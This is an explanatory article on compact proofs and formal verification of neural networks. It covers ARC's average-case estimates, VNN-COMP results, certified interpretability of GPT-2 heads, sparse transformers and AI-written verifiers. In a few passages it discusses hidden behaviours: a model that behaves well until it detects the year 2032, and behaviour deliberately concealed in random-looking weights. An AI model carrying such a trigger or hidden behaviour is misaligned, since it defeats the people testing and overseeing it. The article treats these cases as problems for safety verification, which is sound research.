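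ARC proposes an algorithm that would track the weights during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and pass the record to the estimator. But the estimator can't check that the record is accurate. A mistake in the record can therefore make the estimate wrong, whereas a mistaken interpretation in a compact proof can only loosen the bound. ARC accepts this risk because it wants the error to be small on average over the randomness of training, including any error caused by mistakes in the record. In ARC's alternative, the estimator would check the record itself, but this would multiply the running time by the number of parameters.

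A second worry is that training doesn't choose weights at random. Suppose 20 features are on, and each has an overlap of 0.05 with the feature being read, with a random sign. The interference is typically about 0.22. But there are only about a million possible patterns of signs, so a process that tried them all could pick the one in which all 20 signs are positive, which gives interference of 1.

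Ordinary training is unlikely to make interference worse on training inputs, because that would raise the loss. The random-replacement test is mild evidence that training leaves the noise nearly random, but it covers only one network, on a task where noise is never useful. Interference is a greater concern when the interaction lowers the loss or when the inputs are rare in training. Someone could also deliberately hide a behaviour in weights that look random, and an estimate that assumes independence would miss it.

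Average-case arguments can be unreliable for rare inputs, because a small error in the presumed correlations can change the probability of a rare event by several orders of magnitude, as in the interference example. But sampling misses such events entirely. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test on present-day inputs would reveal this, and a failure that is extremely rare in testing may become common when conditions change. A method that analyzes the weights at least has access to the cause. ARC doesn't consider these problems settled. Hilton's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) directs readers to three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the difficulties of finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities.

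Defenders of average-case arguments can reply that these arguments should be compared only with proofs that somebody can produce. A guarantee that accuracy is at least 0% is true of both a safe network and a sabotaged one, so it offers no protection against hidden behaviour or unlucky noise. If every worst-case proof about a large network is vacuous, people who insist on proof learn nothing from the weights.

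A wrong average-case estimate is harder to notice than a useless proof bound. Nobody will rely on a bound of 0% by mistake, because it is obviously useless. In the interference example, however, the first estimate of two in a million looks just as precise as a correct one, and nothing in the calculation shows that 20 of the features always come on together.

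## What does this mean for verifying large AI systems?

Standard tools for verifying neural networks prove much narrower claims than compact proofs do. A compact proof covers average performance over a whole distribution of inputs, while a standard tool usually starts from a single input, such as a photograph, and proves that no small change to it alters the network's answer. Narrowing the claim lets these tools handle networks with millions of weights and avoids much of the trouble that interference causes.

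### What verification tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares the main verification tools every year. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the outputs. Within a time limit, the tool has to prove the claim or find an allowed input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. The previous round had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

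α,β-CROWN encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. Suppose the input x to a ReLU can be anything from −1 to 1. The output is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below 0. Because the bounds are formulas in x, contributions from different neurons can still cancel. If one neuron contributes x and another −x, the formulas add up to 0, whereas interval propagation adds two ranges and gets anything from −2 to 2.

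The lines are still loose in places, such as x = 0, where the upper line gives 0.5 but the true output is 0. When the final bound isn't good enough, the tool splits the problem into two cases, x positive and x negative, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. Thirty undecided neurons could require 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, so the tool splits only the neurons that seem to matter most.

Verification is manageable over a small region of inputs because most neurons stay on, or stay off, throughout it. A small region probably helps with interference too. If the same features are active across the whole region, a verification tool can compute their interference at the centre and only has to bound how much it varies.

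| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs that one claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Images very close to one test image |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value |
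| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around paraphrases of one sentence |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image generator in the competition has 68 million weights, but only five of its inputs vary. Even tiny transformers are hard to verify. The transformer benchmark uses models with only two or three layers with three attention heads each. These models replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed scaling and shift at test time, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

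For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the tools verify only the small network that reads the vector, not the language model. The box contains the paraphrases that the researchers generated, so the guarantee may not cover other paraphrases.

Most of the claims are local because people don't know how to write down a broader specification. Nobody has a formula that picks out every picture of a dog, so the specification only requires the label to stay the same near a particular picture of a dog. The controllers in the last row are an exception. Their safety conditions are explicit inequalities about a few physical quantities, so a claim can cover the whole state space.

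A local claim still covers far more inputs than anyone could test. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can move by one brightness level in either direction, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images in the neighbourhood. But the proof covers only that neighbourhood, so the tool has to start again for each new image. Verifying the neighbourhoods of 10,000 test images takes more computation than running the network on those images, whereas compact proofs try to take less.

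### Local certificates inside a language model

Researchers have begun to apply the local approach to the internal parts of language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation such as "this attention head attends mainly to the earlier mention of a name" and try to prove that it still holds when the vectors representing the input tokens change slightly.

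One method rules out impossible worst cases by using the fact that attention weights add up to one. Suppose a tool has worked out that three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the tool can't prove that the first weight is larger than the second, because both could be 0.5. But the lowest values already add up to one, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

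The researchers tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier work had classified as detectors of repeated tokens. They used 60 sentences with a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005 in each coordinate, they could certify one head's main target in all 60 sentences but the other's in only one. With changes of up to 0.002, they could certify neither.

These neighbourhoods are so small that they contain no other sentence. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of an actual token. For later layers and the model's final output, the method relies on an error term that the researchers estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so these results are closer to careful estimates than to worst-case proofs. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method took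 about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

### Proving things about an AI or about its outputs

Some researchers hope to prove much more than local robustness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so if the model leaves something out, the system can still do harm even if the proof is correct.

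In the competition, the specification is a region and a label. For a general-purpose AI system, somebody would have to write down what counts as harm, and Filan pressed Gross on this point. A proof that a model predicts its training data well wouldn't show that it avoids a rare catastrophe, or distinguish good answers from ones that only look good.

Gross thought a crude specification might be enough if the proof were short. A proof could show that, for every possible text up to some length, a second model would judge the response safe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so checking them one by one is infeasible. The proof would also have to cover the second model, which would have interference of its own.

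Gross defended weak specifications with the example of a web browser. A proof that a browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button must also rule out attackers running their own code in the browser, because that code could print things. Similarly, a very short proof of a weak safety property might reveal how the model produces its answers, and people could then judge whether those answers are good. Filan replied that being able to find such proofs was so strong an assumption that it was a reason for pessimism, and Gross agreed.

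To get a guarantee, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI produces than about the AI itself. A language model could write an ordinary program to control a critical system, and a proof about that program wouldn't need to involve the language model's weights. This avoids superposition, but it works only for tasks that a program can do well. Filan pointed out that aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because people do some parts of the job better than any program that engineers could verify. Gross acknowledged that some high-stakes tasks might need a system too messy for this approach.

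### Proof length as a yardstick

The length of the best available proof could measure how well people understand a large model, even if nobody ever proves that the model is safe. Gross chose proofs because other scores are easier to cheat. If a score rewards only faithfulness, the whole network counts as a perfect explanation of itself. If the score also rewards brevity, "it computes the maximum" counts as a perfect explanation of a Max-of-K network, although it leaves out how the network does so.

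Using the whole network as the explanation doesn't help with a proof, because the proof is then brute force. The explanation "it computes the maximum" doesn't help either, because the proof still has to show that these particular weights do that.

In conversation with Filan, Gross suggested looking at how proof length grows. Brute force takes roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs. The best one could hope for is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, enough to read each once. With a million weights and a million inputs, brute force takes about 10¹² steps and the best case about two million. The explanation of the ReLU layer in modular addition gets close to the best case for that layer, although its bounds are more than ten times too large.

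By this standard, Gross said, everyone's interpretability work is "horrible". Researchers can do slightly better than brute force with long proofs and get slightly non-vacuous bounds with short ones, but there is little in between. He expects that almost any interpretation of a frontier model more complicated than "the network treats these two inputs the same" would make the bound vacuous. Even that simple interpretation only merges inputs in pairs, which shortens the proof by half at most.

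Many published explanations would do badly because they account for one behaviour of a small part of a model on a small set of inputs, where brute force is already quick. Gross therefore values methods that try to cover the whole network and the whole dataset, such as crosscoders.

He thinks the field is doing decently at discovering how networks can accomplish things, but is nowhere close to showing that a network will never do something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

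In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation and use them to compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods. They call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these qualities into account.

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately. Suppose two coins both land heads, and the explanation is that they always land the same way. Each coin still has a probability of ½ of landing heads, but the probability that both do is ½ instead of ¼, so the co-explanation is a factor of two, or one bit. A proof shorter than brute force needs something similar, since it has to cover many inputs with one argument.

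They also favour explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. A similar test applies to compact proofs, where a patch to an interpretation is worth adding if it tightens the bound enough to justify the longer proof.

The two approaches measure simplicity differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider counting the things an explanation mentions, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that generates it. None of these measures running time. A program that tries all 16.8 million inputs of a Max-of-4 network takes only a few lines to write, but running it gives the longest proof. A measure of description length might therefore reward brute force, which proof length penalises.

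Measuring understanding by short proofs also has a practical weakness, since a researcher can be right about the algorithm and still score badly because of noise from interference. A better inequality would raise the score without new insight into the algorithm. Filan suggested grading interpretability by how much of the gap between brute force and a perfect proof it closes. Gross answered that much of this gap may be impossible to close, and that the right comparison is with the best proofs that exist, which nobody knows.

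### Changing the network

Gross has not run into a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, but his optimism depends on being able to change the model. He doesn't expect useful compact proofs about large models that companies deploy exactly as they trained them. When the stakes are high enough, developers could instead alter a model to fit the parts they understand.

The simplest change that could make a network easier to verify is to shrink weights that do nothing useful. In the Max-of-4 network that the researchers traced, the row-diff chain's bound of 97 on the attention error is proportional to the size of each of the four remainder matrices. If fine-tuning shrank the two that belong to Q and K to a quarter of their size, the bound would fall by a factor of 16, to about 6, and the proved accuracy would roughly double. The network would probably lose no real accuracy. Gross described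 this plan in 2025 but had no results to report at the time.

Gross's remedy for interference is to arrange the features' directions systematically, and coding theory offers suitable patterns. In 1,024 dimensions, a construction based on Kerdock codes gives 513 sets of 1,024 perpendicular directions, or 525,312 directions. Any two of them overlap by either 0 or 1/32 (about 0.03).

For the 100,000 random directions discussed earlier, a bound based only on the largest overlap can guarantee correct readings for at most two active features. With the systematic pattern, the same argument covers up to 15, since 16/32 reaches the threshold of one half. A layer with 100 active features would still need a proof about which ones occur together.

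Getting a network to use these directions is harder, because a fixed pattern limits training's ability to place features where they interfere least. Gross suggested the idea for future research and had no trained example.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then take input from only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

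The researchers measured the effect on 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed target. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predict code equally well.

Sparsity should make proofs easier because there are fewer errors to add up. If 1,000 errors with random signs reach a neuron, the triangle inequality overestimates the typical total by a factor of about 32. With ten errors, the factor is about 3. However, Gao and colleagues checked their circuits with mean ablation, which gives no guarantee, and didn't try to prove anything.

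Their circuits also show how much a proof would still have to cover. The main components that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A proof about the whole model would have to bound the effect of the other 32. In the circuit for a task that involves counting nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 such connections.

Understanding the bracket circuit revealed a failure. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. When they lengthened the list, the model closed a nested list as if it were flat. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Any valid proof about bracket matching would have to exclude such lists or count them as errors.

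Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using learned maps to translate between their activations. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if somebody could also bound the translation error, which runs into the same problem of interference in the dense model.

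*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up on this work by examining single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. That is useful for a proof that has to account for every weight, but the remaining weights would still need a bound.

Researchers already train image classifiers so that a verification tool can prove things about them. One common method computes interval bounds during training and adds a penalty when they are too loose to guarantee the right label. The network learns weights for which a bound that is quick to compute is also reasonably tight. The 2026 competition includes six classifiers trained with a method of this kind. The first column below gives the largest change allowed to each pixel value, and "proved accuracy" is the share of test images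 that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
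| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Modern classifiers without this training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Requiring a guarantee against changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by another 26 points. These are among the best results from such training.

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 may be more robust than the tool could prove. It has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard network but lower proved accuracy, and the tool ran out of time on more than twice as many images. If each network is robust on all the images that timed out, the wide network's true robust accuracy is 74.6% and the standard network's is 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 problems reached the 1,000-second limit, using almost five weeks of computation without an answer.

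With this kind of training, gradient descent can produce weights that are easier to bound, but accuracy can drop severely. The crosscoder penalty, by contrast, did not change the weights. A training penalty for compact proofs would have to tighten bounds over a distribution of inputs, and none of the competition's main benchmarks tests this on a language model.

### Proofs that AI writes

AI systems can now do much of the work of building verification tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second overall, solving 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. Vibecheck combines several known techniques with a case-splitting method for graphics cards that its developers think may be new.

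Vibecheck's verdicts are not proofs that others can check. The competition accepts a verdict of "the claim holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The 94 include cases where NeuralSAT reported a counterexample without supplying one. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce a proof with each verdict that a claim holds.

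In a compact proof, the argument Q shows that the program C never overstates a network's performance. If an AI writes both C and Q in a proof assistant, a programming language whose compiler accepts only valid proofs, people don't have to trust the AI's code, as they would if it wrote only C. They would still have to read the theorem to check that it is the guarantee they want. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to this kind of theorem proving on seL4, an operating-system kernel.

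Gross expects AI to make such work much cheaper. He told Filan that verifying ordinary software typically takes ten to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so the 30 million lines of Linux would need at least 300 million. Nobody would pay people to write that much, but computers could write it. He sees proof assistants as a limit, because their running time can grow much faster than the size of the program they check. In his doctoral work, he estimated that one proof would take more than 4 million years to check, and he attributes such figures almost entirely to inefficient proof assistants.

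Better search could help a great deal with compact proofs, because the time spent finding a proof doesn't count towards its length. People wrote all 102 proof strategies for the Max-of-K networks, and an AI might find an inequality that handles the four remainders better than the row-diff chain does. Search might also help with interference. If there is a short certificate that interference is small, but finding it takes an enormous search, an AI could do that search once and everyone else could check the result quickly.

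For a given network and bound, the shortest proof has a fixed length, so better search might find it but can't shorten it. If every proof of a useful bound for a particular model is nearly as long as brute force, a better mathematician, human or artificial, couldn't find a short one. Nobody has shown whether this is true of trained language models.

AI can replace the network with one that is easier to verify. Gross would first simplify the messy model and learn how it works, then have an AI write a new system from scratch that follows the same principles. The shortest proof about the new system could be much shorter than the shortest one about the original, but the guarantee would apply only to the new system.
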